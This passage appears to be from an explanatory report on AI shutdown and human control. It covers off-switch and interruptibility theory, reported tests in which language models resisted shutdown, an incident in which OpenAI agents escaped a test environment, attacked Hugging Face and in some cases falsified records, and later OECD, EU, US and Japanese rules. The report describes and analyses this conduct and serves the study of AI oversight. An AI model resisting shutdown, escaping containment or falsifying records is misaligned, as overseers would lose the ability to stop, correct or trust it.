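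The difference matters when it rains. Once the robot is outside, its best next action is to carry the box, worth 1, but half the time the button forces it to stop, worth 0. Ignoring γ, Q-learning values the trip at 1 because it uses only the value of the best action. Sarsa values it at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, less than the 0.6 for sorting, so the Sarsa robot stays indoors. Orseau and Armstrong changed one step to correct this. After an interruption, their "Safe-Sarsa" updates its estimate with an action chosen in the robot's usual way instead of the one the button imposed.

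The proof holds only if the button sometimes fails while the robot is learning, because a robot that always stops at the same point never finds out what lies beyond it. These failures become rarer over time. Under one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong allow, the robot might ignore one press in ten after 100 visits to a situation and one in a hundred after 10,000 visits. This may be tolerable in a closed space, but not on a street. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the button could become reliable faster.

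They also assumed that the robot has the right reward function and, for Q-learning and Sarsa, that it can get from any situation to any other, which is untrue of a robot that can fall off a bridge. They were unsure whether policy-search methods, which adjust a system's behaviour directly, could easily have the same property. Developers now use such methods to train language models by reinforcement learning, so the result does not automatically apply to those models.

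A safely interruptible robot also learns nothing from its interruptions. Its learning method is designed to ignore that people want it indoors, so it will keep going out in the rain and somebody will have to keep fetching it.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) took the opposite approach and treated a press of the switch as evidence about what people want. Its robot tries to do what is best for a human but does not know exactly what that is. The robot can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer, by proposing the action and letting the human allow it or switch the robot off.

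Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which it is.

- Acting: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- Switching off: 0
- Deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never does better by bypassing a perfectly rational human than by deferring to her, because she allows an action only when it is good. If the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad, deferring is strictly better.

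Real people make mistakes. Suppose the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and the human makes the wrong choice at rate e. Acting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If the robot defers, she allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e:

0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 20 × e = 9 − 11e

The robot stops deferring when 9 − 11e falls below 7, that is, when e exceeds 2/11, or about 18 per cent. The limit depends heavily on the robot's confidence:

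| Probability that the action is good | Acting | Deferring | Robot defers while the human errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14e | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10e | never errs |

(In the first row, the robot's alternative to deferring is to switch itself off, since acting is worth less than nothing.)

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, an imperfect human errs less often when more is at stake, so a fixed error rate is a simplification. They accept that a robot should sometimes refuse to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But a robot that wrongly rates an adult's judgement no higher than a toddler's will ignore the adult for the same reason.

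The table shows a problem with relying on doubt. As a robot learns what people want, it becomes more confident and moves down the table, so a well-trained robot has less reason to accept correction than a new one. A developer could keep it unsure, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise warns that too much uncertainty makes a robot inefficient, since it keeps asking. Asking also takes time. At 90 per cent confidence, asking even a perfect human gains the robot only 2, so it stops asking if a late delivery would lose more than that.

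The robot in this game can learn about the human's wishes only from her decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, study the matter itself and then decide.

### A plus sign in the wrong place

The robot's doubts help only if they include the possibility that is true. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined what happens when they do not. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the theory behind the off-switch game.)

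In Carey's example, an action is worth 2 − 52θ. The number θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The action gains 2 if θ is 0 and loses 50 if θ is 1. But in one robot out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so when θ is 1, the robot calculates a gain of 54.

The human sees that θ is 1 and orders the robot to stop. The faulty robot correctly takes her order as evidence that θ is 1. Under its formula, this makes the action look even better, so it carries on. This happens in 5 per cent of cases (0.1 × 0.5) and contributes −2.5 to the average result. Since no other case can yield more than 2, the human loses on average whatever she orders.

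Carey then gives the robot a hard-coded override that makes it stop when told, whatever it has calculated. Now the human can begin by ordering a safe action worth 1. A sound robot obeys. A faulty one ignores this order, but the override stops it before it does harm, so the result is 0. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The loss returns if the faulty robot can find a route that avoids the point at which the override works.

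This is the strongest objection to the off-switch game, because people want an off switch mainly for cases in which the designers have made a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had listed such errors as a subject for later work. Carey recommends that obedience to a stop command depend on one small module that engineers can verify, rather than on every other part of the system being right. The two approaches are compatible, since a robot can ask when it is unsure and also have an override for cases in which it is sure but wrong.

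### When the human cannot see everything

A delivery robot sees the obstacle in front of it, while its operator may know that the road beyond is closed. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) studied cases like this, in which the robot and the human each have information the other lacks. They found that the robot may do best to bypass the human, even when the human is perfectly rational and they share the same aims.

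In their example, an AI assistant has some code for deleting files. The code is either "legacy", which works on version 1.0 of the human's operating system, or "modern", which works on version 2.0. Only the assistant knows which code it has, and only the human knows which version she uses. All four combinations are equally likely:

| Human's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
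| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The pair can raise the average to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The human can then infer from the question that the code is modern.

Giving the human more information can improve the average result but leave her making fewer of the decisions. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the human can see only the first digit of her version number, the assistant always asks before running code. If she can see the whole number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one kind of code without asking, and the average result rises from 1 to 4/3.

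The assistant could tell her which code it has, and Garber and colleagues agree that if it can pass on everything it knows, always deferring is again among the best plans. But when the assistant can send only a limited number of different messages, as with a coding agent's short approval requests, adding one more can lead it to defer less. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) instead models a human who can send the robot a message, and shows that she has no incentive to lie.

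In the file example, the human benefits when the assistant bypasses her, but this assumes that both have exactly the same aims. If the assistant's aims are slightly wrong, it will also bypass her when she has good reason to refuse.

### Thornley's theorems and some ways round them

Soares and colleagues proved their results for systems that maximise an expected score. Thornley wanted to know whether the problem was wider, and proved three theorems about systems that meet weaker conditions. Roughly, they state:

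1. A system that prefers its button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it.
2. A system that discriminates well enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
3. A system patient enough to be useful will accept costs now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will pay.

The last theorem is the most worrying for a developer. Suppose staff will certainly stop the delivery robot tomorrow unless it acts today to prevent this. If it values tomorrow's deliveries at 90 per cent of today's, it will give up as many as 18 deliveries today to save 20 tomorrow. If it values them at 10 per cent, it will give up only 2. But the impatient robot also won't give up 3 deliveries today to charge its battery for tomorrow, so few people would buy it.

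A designer can avoid the theorems' conclusions only by building a system that violates at least one of their conditions. Thornley briefly examined each condition and found none for which it was clear both that a useful system could violate it and that doing so would help.

Thorstad questions the condition that a system cares only about the results of interfering with its button, and not about the interference itself. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, he asks the dog to drop it, and it does. The dog prefers to eat it, but has a different preference once he has asked. A system might similarly prefer to stay on and still comply with a request to shut down. This describes obedience well but is less convincing about prevention, since an obedient dog may also learn to eat things when its owner isn't looking.

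Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) proposes a system with incomplete preferences. A delivery robot of this kind prefers 20 deliveries by six o'clock to 19, and 10 deliveries by noon to 9. But it has no preference between running until six and stopping at noon, however many deliveries it makes in each case. This differs from indifference because one more delivery before six does not make the robot prefer to keep running. An indifferent robot, as Carey had shown, will avoid its shutdown button if it gains even slightly by doing so, for instance by using the button's parts for something else.

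In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025), Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents in small grid worlds to have roughly no preference about how long they run. This shows that the idea can work in training, but a grid world is much simpler than a street. A robot without such a preference may also have no reason to repair a broken stop receiver, so its designers would have to make maintenance part of its job.

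*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines this idea with the off-switch game's uncertainty about what people want. Non-Archimedean utilities are scores in which no amount of one good can make up for losing another. A system with such utilities could, for example, rank obeying a stop command above any number of deliveries.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) goes further and proposes a system whose goal is to be shut down. If such a system escaped human control, it would press its own shutdown button. The drawback, which Soares and colleagues had pointed out, is that the system might threaten or harm people to make them press the button. The paper argues that this danger is not so serious. That is plausible if the system can reach the button itself, but then it may press it before doing any work. If people keep the button out of its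 reach so that it works first, it again has a reason to manipulate them.

Most of these designs reduce performance somewhat. Thorstad calls this loss a "safety tax" and argues that developers need to know how strongly systems really resist shutdown, and why, before they can judge whether the loss is worth accepting.

### Self-preservation or conflicting instructions

In tests, some leading language models have interfered with their own shutdown, sometimes even after being explicitly told to allow it. Researchers disagree about why.

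One interpretation is that the models have acquired a tendency to preserve themselves, as the argument about fetching coffee predicts. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who published one of the most thorough studies in 2026, concluded more cautiously that resistance to shutdown can arise in some leading models and may be hard to eliminate.

The other interpretation is that the models had a task to finish and a conflicting order that would prevent them from finishing it, and that some of them gave priority to the task. According to Thorstad, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found in 2025 that clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in three leading models. It also disappeared when the models learned that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. This is good evidence against a strong drive for self-preservation, since a system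 with such a drive should resist more when it learns that its replacement is ready.

The two explanations are more alike than they first appear. The robot that took a detour round the staff also avoided shutdown only to make its deliveries, not to survive. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were likewise trying to complete a task. An unfinished task can therefore be enough to make a system resist shutdown, and an operator whose stop command fails has the same problem whatever the cause.

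The remedy depends on the cause. If the problem is ambiguity, developers can largely solve it by stating clearly that a stop command takes priority over the task. If training has produced a more general tendency to avoid shutdown, clear wording may hide it in tests without removing it. Thorstad points out that the study by Schlatter and colleagues involved a single task in which no significant harm was at stake, and that most of the resistance that remained after clearer instructions came from one of thirteen models. He is right that this is weak evidence for a catastrophe, but it is a good reason for developers to test the stop command in the middle of a task, when people are most likely to need it. *ShutdownMod* (2026) aims to turn any record of an agent's actions into such a test. If a model still resists across many different tasks after a clear instruction, ambiguity will not be enough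 to explain the resistance.

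## From voluntary principle to legal duty, 2019 to 2026

Human control can mean that a person makes the final decision, or that a person can stop a machine. The principle Japan proposed to the G7 in April 2016 was broad enough to cover both. Later drafters often separated them. The OECD at first kept only control over decisions, and American states concentrated on systems that escape control, but the EU put both into one binding article.

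### What the OECD took from Japan

On 22 May 2019 ministers adopted the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which the organisation describes as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The recommendation is not legally binding, but the OECD expects adhering countries to do their best to carry it out. A month later, G20 leaders meeting in Osaka welcomed principles drawn from it.

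The 2019 text was brief about human control. Those who build or run AI were to adopt safeguards "such as capacity for human determination", suited to the context and the state of the art. The quoted phrase refers to control over decisions. The principle on robustness, security and safety, where one would expect a provision for shutdown, dealt with reliable operation, traceable records and risk management. It included none of the three countermeasures (shutdown, disconnection and repair) in the Conference toward AI Network Society's *Draft AI R&D Guidelines* (2017).

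Yet Japan had helped to start the work. Jerry Sheehan, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, told Japan Spotlight in March 2024 that it began in 2016 "with a good push from Japan". Tsuchiya lists a conference that the OECD held with the Japanese ministry in October 2017. An entry in the OECD's policy database, *AI R&D Guidelines*, describes the 2017 guidelines as a basis for discussion at the G7 and the OECD. *Pathways to AI Governance Coordination*, a paper from the University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives, says the 2016 proposal "catalyzed international attention" to the need for AI governance.

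Most of these witnesses had reasons to be generous, since they were Japanese or were speaking to a Japanese magazine. They also spoke about the agenda, not the wording. The OECD attributes the draft to a group of more than 50 experts from government, business, trade unions, universities and civil society, which met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. It doesn't mention the Japanese guidelines in its account of the drafting.

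Japan seems to have failed to persuade the OECD's drafters to address loss of control. In Intellectual Property Watch's *Artificial Intelligence Holds Enticing Promise, Needs Framework, Say OECD, Microsoft, IEEE* (2018), a Japanese official named Tominaga lists loss of control and a lack of transparency as risks for countries to tackle together. The OECD's principles of the following year do not mention loss of control. The term "human-centric", which the G7's ministers used in a declaration in September 2017, was more successful. It is much easier to agree with because it doesn't commit anybody to building an off switch.

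*OECD recommendation on Artificial Intelligence adopted* (2019), from the Permanent Delegation of Japan to the OECD, shows what the Japanese government valued in the recommendation. At the signing, Vice-Minister Watanabe spoke about public trust and about taking the discussion to the G20, which Japan was chairing that year. The recommendation gave Japan the international framework it had wanted since Takamatsu, but did not include Japan's principle of controllability.

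### Overriding, repairing and decommissioning

Five years later, in the revision of May 2024, the OECD added the ability to stop a system to its AI principles. Under the revised text, mechanisms should be in place, "as appropriate", so that AI systems that risk causing undue harm or show undesired behaviour can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed".

Only repair appears in both this list and the Japanese one. Overriding a delivery robot means replacing its choice with another, for example by steering it round a child, after which the robot may continue on its way. Decommissioning it means taking it out of service for good. The Japanese "shutdown" falls between the two. Operators need it most often, because they may want to stop the robot now and decide about its future later. The OECD list has no equivalent to disconnection, which the Japanese list includes.

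The standard for countermeasures also differed. In 2017 developers were to pay attention to whether countermeasures "are effective", while in 2024 the OECD called for them to be safe. The word "safely" was added late and does not appear in the proposal in OECD (2024), the April 2024 report on which ministers based the revision. It improves the text, because stopping a system is not always safe.

The revised principle does not state whether humans or machines should do the overriding, although the OECD's introduction to the revised text mentions "human interaction". The Japanese drafters had at least specified humans or other trustworthy AI.

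The new clause probably did not come from Japan's list. The OECD report connects it with discussions at the United Kingdom's November 2023 summit about humans losing control of AI, and doesn't cite the countermeasures of 2017. Elsewhere the report gives the Japanese guidelines as an example of national guidance "largely aligned" with the OECD's principles, although the guidelines came two years earlier. The OECD seems to have arrived at a similar list for similar reasons, after language models had led heads of government to discuss loss of control.

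The revision also replaced "human determination" with "human agency and oversight". An expert group in Brussels had been using that phrase since 2019.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The European Commission appointed 52 experts in 2018 to advise it on AI. They published their *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019, with "human agency and oversight" as the first of seven requirements. The guidelines were voluntary. They distinguish three forms of oversight:

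- Human in the loop: a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system.
- Human on the loop: a person can intervene while the system is being designed, and monitors it once it runs.
- Human in command: people oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decide when and how to use it. They may decide not to use it at all.

When a company uses hiring software, a recruiter who approves each rejection is in the loop. A colleague who watches the rejection rates and can have the software changed is on the loop. A personnel director who can stop using the software and have people read the applications instead is in command.

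The experts wrote that the first form is often neither possible nor desirable. A delivery robot, for example, can't wait for approval of every movement. The forms also don't replace one another, since a city council may be in command of the robots on its streets while nobody is on the loop.

The experts' most useful rule is that, other things being equal, the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. Under the Japanese guidelines, by contrast, expectations were lowest for the systems that were hardest to control.

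The guidelines ended with a checklist that included the stop switch again. Developers were to check whether they had provided a stop button or procedure to abort an operation safely, and whether this ended the process entirely, ended part of it or handed control to a person. The Brussels group had again combined the two meanings of control, at about the time the OECD kept only one.

In its August 2019 comparison, Japan's communications ministry (MIC) put the European requirement and the OECD's "human determination" in the same row as its own principle of controllability. Of the texts in that row, only the Japanese one lists ways to switch a system off.

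### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. It places the strictest ordinary duties on "high-risk" systems, which include programs that help select job applicants or assess people's credit, and AI safety components in products such as lifts. The act distinguishes the "provider", who develops a system or puts its name on it, from the "deployer", who uses it at work. Article 14 covers human oversight.

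Under paragraph 1, a European provider must design a high-risk system, including suitable tools for people to interact with it, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This goes further than in 2017, when a developer only had to pay attention to whether supervision was effective.

Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably have foreseen. Oversight matters particularly for risks that remain after the provider has met the act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. It therefore supplements those requirements, and a provider can't use it as an excuse for a bad model.

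Paragraph 3 requires measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" and divides them between the provider and the deployer. The provider builds some into the system, where this is technically feasible, and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. For example, a provider can build a screen that shows the reasons for a score, but only the deployer can give staff the time to read them.

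Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when something is wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state"

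The last two items are the two kinds of control. A recruiter who reverses a rejection uses the first, and one who halts the program after it starts rejecting everybody over fifty uses the second. The Japanese countermeasures left open whether a switch could stop the system in a dangerous condition, but the words about a safe state rule this out.

The item on automation bias is weaker because a warning made little difference in the Commission's own experiment with recruiters and bankers. If the clause is read carelessly, a provider could comply by adding a sentence to the manual.

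Paragraph 5 applies to remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares the faces in a station with a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their errors are independent, both will confirm one false match in a hundred. But they will look at the same two blurred pictures, and if the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the figure rises to 5.5 in a hundred. Separate verification is therefore important, because a second officer who simply countersigns the first one's verdict adds very little protection against errors.

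EU or national law may set the two-person rule aside as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. In these fields a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the people with the most to lose from an error may have only one person checking the match, or whatever other protection national law gives them.

Article 14 is mainly a duty of design. The duty to carry out the oversight is in Article 26, under which deployers must assign it to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. If a deployer has reason to think that a system presents a serious kind of risk covered by the act, it must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Providers and deployers who break these rules face fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.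 (Smaller companies pay the lower of the two.)

### New dates and an unfinished standard

Most of these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days before that date. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act, such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

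The delay also exempts some older systems. Under the act's transitional rules, if a high-risk system is already on the market when the duties begin, they apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities must comply by a deadline in 2030. A company that sells a hiring program in November 2027 and makes no significant changes to its design may therefore never have to redesign the program's human oversight.

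The postponement came partly because companies lacked the technical standards they needed. Article 14 requires "effective" oversight without specifying how many alarms a person can handle or how fast a stop must work. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to supply this kind of detail by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. The draft standard prEN 18229-1 covers human oversight, along with logging and transparency.

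Providers can comply without following a standard. But once the Commission has published a reference to a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A draft doesn't create this presumption.

Leaving so much to the standard is uncomfortable, because whether a recruiter has enough time to disagree with a program is partly a question of fairness, and engineers on a committee, many of them from the companies concerned, will have a large part in answering it. But legislators would hardly have done better by putting a number in the act for every system, from lifts to loan assessment.

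### A hiring tool under the article

Suppose a supermarket chain advertises 20 jobs and receives 2,000 applications. It uses a program that gives every applicant a score, passes the 200 with the highest scores to a recruiter and rejects the other 1,800. The act treats this program as high-risk. It exempts programs that only perform minor preparatory tasks, unless they profile people, as this one does.

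The provider has to give the recruiter a system she can oversee. The screen should show her which parts of an application lowered its score, what the program was tested on and where it is unreliable, for instance with careers that include long breaks. She needs a button that puts a rejected applicant back into consideration. The provider must also explain these measures in its instructions, because the chain cannot carry out measures it doesn't know about.

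The chain then has to choose the recruiter, train her and give her real authority. Reviewing all 1,800 rejected applications at three minutes each would take her 90 hours, and the program would save the chain very little. A random sample of 90 would take four and a half hours.

Suppose the program has wrongly rejected 36 people, or 2 per cent of the 1,800. On average, the sample will contain about two of them, and the chance that it contains none is roughly one in six. So she will probably learn that the program makes this kind of mistake. She can then have it corrected, but unless she goes back through the other applications, around 34 suitable people will still not get an interview.

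In the experts' terms, the sample puts her on the loop, where she can judge the program, but the rejected applicants need somebody in the loop to judge their cases. The article does not require a chain to offer both, and the choice depends on what is proportionate. The act also helps applicants by requiring deployers to tell people when they use such a system to make or assist decisions about them and, in many cases, to explain the system's role in the decision on request.

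The stop function matters even though this program moves no machinery. If the program sends rejections within seconds, stopping it on Wednesday does nothing for applicants who heard from it on Monday. Holding every rejection for two days lets the recruiter stop the program before most of the harm is done. In the safe state, no more messages go out, the applications wait for a person, and the chain extends its deadline.

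The chain can meet all of these requirements even if the recruiter agrees with the program every time. Testing her with planted errors would reveal this, and the standard would be a good place to require such tests.

### Loss of control as a regulated risk

Article 14 was written for providers that know what their system is for. A general-purpose model can be used to write poems, screen job applicants or attack servers, so the EU gave such models separate rules. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

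The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, shows providers how to meet these rules. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that providers of the most advanced models must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It describes loss of control as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed among the possible causes.

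This is close to the definition of loss of control that Kurosaka gave at the OECD forum in 2016, but it now comes with commitments. A provider that signs the code commits to deciding in advance how much risk is acceptable, testing the model against that limit and going ahead only if the model stays within it. Otherwise the provider has to reduce the risk, which may mean restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, whereas in 2017 a developer could release a system even if its tests went badly.

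The code is voluntary, but the duties behind it are legally binding. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it assesses and reduces systemic risks. The Commission has been able to fine such companies since August 2026. It can also ask them to withdraw or recall a model, though this comes too late if the model's weights are already public.

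California's SB 1047 would have required developers to have the ability to shut down a very large model completely before they began to train it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which has no shutdown requirement. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report certain incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

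SB 53 goes further than the older texts in one respect, because it covers models that a company uses only internally. The framework must address the risk that such a model evades oversight, and the company must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments. The Japanese guidelines exempted work in secure closed spaces, and the EU's act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market. After July 2026, California's choice to cover internal use looks the wisest of the three.

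California's definitions of a reportable incident are narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents took full control of somebody else's server but hurt nobody, so their attack on Hugging Face would not qualify under that heading. Another heading covers models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. Some of the agents falsified records, but the deception must also show a materially greater catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the falsification meets these conditions, which is a problem for a rule meant to produce quick warnings.

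New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, largely follows the Californian model but sets a shorter deadline. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

At the federal level there is only a promise, which no court can enforce. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. NDTV Profit lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

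| Instrument | Legal force | Main duty | Time limit for reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | voluntary way to meet binding duties | assess loss of control; go ahead only if the risk is acceptable | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California, SB 53 | binding | publish a risk framework; report critical incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | binding from January 2027 | much as in California | 72 hours |
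| White House accord | none | internal controls, external auditor, board committee | no statutory deadline |

Like the Japanese guidelines of 2017, the accord leaves companies to regulate themselves. An outside auditor would improve on the guidelines, which provided for no checking. But a company that dismisses its auditor breaks only a promise, and the companies under the most pressure from competitors are the most likely to do so.

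### What became of controllability in Japan

The Conference toward AI Network Society left users out of its 2017 guidelines and turned to them next in its *Draft AI Utilization Principles* (2018). None of the draft's ten principles is called controllability, but the contents of the earlier controllability principle had moved to several other places.

Control over decisions became "human intervention", part of a principle of proper utilisation. The Conference asked when a person should decide whether to accept an AI's judgement, and suggested considering the rights and wishes of the people affected, how reliable the AI is compared with a human, the time available, and the user's ability. These are good criteria. They explain why a person should review a rejected job application, where a day's delay does little harm, and why nobody should have to approve a car's emergency stop.

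Stopping a system was listed under cooperation, as one measure that users and others might take together after an accident. Loss of control was listed under collaboration, as a risk of connecting one's own AI to other people's. The Conference also now distinguished more carefully among those whom AI affects, with separate categories for a taxi firm, its passengers and a pedestrian whom the taxi might hit. But most of the detailed points were only things that users "may be expected" to do, and the Conference presented many as questions for discussion.

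By the time the final guidelines for users came out in August 2019, the Cabinet Office had produced a text for the whole government. *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト* (上河辺, 2023) describes it as the government's unified set of principles and notes that Japan proposed it to the G20. The text, available as Digital Watch's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, has seven principles, none of which is controllability. Under one of them, people "must judge and decide for themselves" how to use AI, and society should make sure that they do not depend on it too much. That principle does not address what happens when someone tries to switch a system off.

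The word "controllability" returned in April 2024, when two ministries merged the earlier guidance into the *AI Guidelines for Business*. Under safety, the guidelines state that businesses should, where necessary, ensure controllability so that humans can control the AI, including through monitoring and countermeasures. This restores "ensure" and "humans", which had both disappeared from the principle before July 2017, although "where necessary" weakens them somewhat. The guidelines cover control over decisions under fairness, where businesses should consider having a person step in at the right moment instead of leaving a judgement to the AI alone.

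The guidelines are not binding, but for a while it seemed Japan might go further. In February 2024 a project team of the governing Liberal Democratic Party outlined a bill that imposed notification and reporting duties on developers of advanced AI. Ichikawa (2025), in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, suggests that the party worried less about risks in Japan than about criticism from abroad if an accident happened and Japan had no suitable law.

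The act parliament passed in May 2025 contains no such duties. It is a basic law, which sets up a headquarters under the prime minister, provides for a national plan and describes everyone's responsibilities. Businesses are to cooperate with the government, which can investigate cases where AI has infringed people's rights, and give guidance and advice, but the act sets no penalties. Its basic concepts mention transparency but not controllability, so the principle Japan had brought to the G7 did not become a legal duty at home.

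Ichikawa attributes Japan's preference for soft law mainly to culture. In this account, Japanese people tend to see robots as friends and worry less than Westerners that AI will one day threaten humanity, so few of them want strict rules in advance. Only 2.5 per cent of the sentences in Japan's AI strategy of 2022 concerned governance, compared with 65 per cent in the EU's paper of 2020. But the EU's paper was largely about how to regulate AI, so its high figure is unsurprising. The cultural explanation also fits badly with the fact that Japanese experts were among the first in any government to write about losing control of AI, in 2016.

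Ichikawa also argues, more convincingly, that most Japanese companies follow government recommendations because that is how business and the state deal with each other. If so, soft law has more force in Japan than the same words would elsewhere. Ichikawa acknowledges two gaps: guidelines often do not reach small firms, and people with bad intentions ignore them. A third gap is that many of the most capable models are built by foreign companies, which have no such tradition.

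### Whether the duties came too late

The dates alone are strong evidence that they did. European employers will not have to assign a competent person to oversee their hiring programs until more than eleven and a half years after the Takamatsu meeting. When OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026, governments had been discussing loss of control for a decade, but no law prescribed how OpenAI had to seal that environment or how quickly it had to stop the test.

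Defenders of early soft law can reply that it gives legislators wording they need for later laws. Sheehan told Japan Spotlight that countries can put the OECD's principles into their own legislation and add enforcement, and the EU adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system. The AI Act is even more closely linked to the Brussels experts' guidelines. Its preamble refers to them, and Article 14 contains versions of their stop button, power to override and freedom not to use a system at all.

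A binding law passed in 2017 might also have been a bad one. The European Parliament was then thinking about physical robots with kill switches. Even the Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them during the negotiations as these models became important. If the act had come into force quickly and unchanged, it would not have covered the systems that now cause the most concern about loss of control.

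This defence is weaker than it looks, because neither kind of control was new to the law. The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation on 27 April 2016, two days before the ministers met in Takamatsu. It gives people the right to have a human review certain decisions a computer has made about them. By then, European machinery law had required emergency stops on most machines for many years. Soft law helped apply these two ideas to software that changes as it learns, and added useful detail such as the three forms of oversight.

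The delay was easier to justify for some duties than for others. Nobody in 2017 could have written a sound technical rule for shutting down thousands of agents that exchange messages, and a bad one might have done more harm than good. But a duty to report serious failures does not depend on how the technology works, and airlines, railways and drug companies had reported accidents for decades. If AI developers had been required to do the same from the start, regulators writing the rules of the 2020s would have had several years of cases to learn from. Even now, California's developers report to a state office, and SB 53 does not require them to notify the company whose servers their agents have entered.
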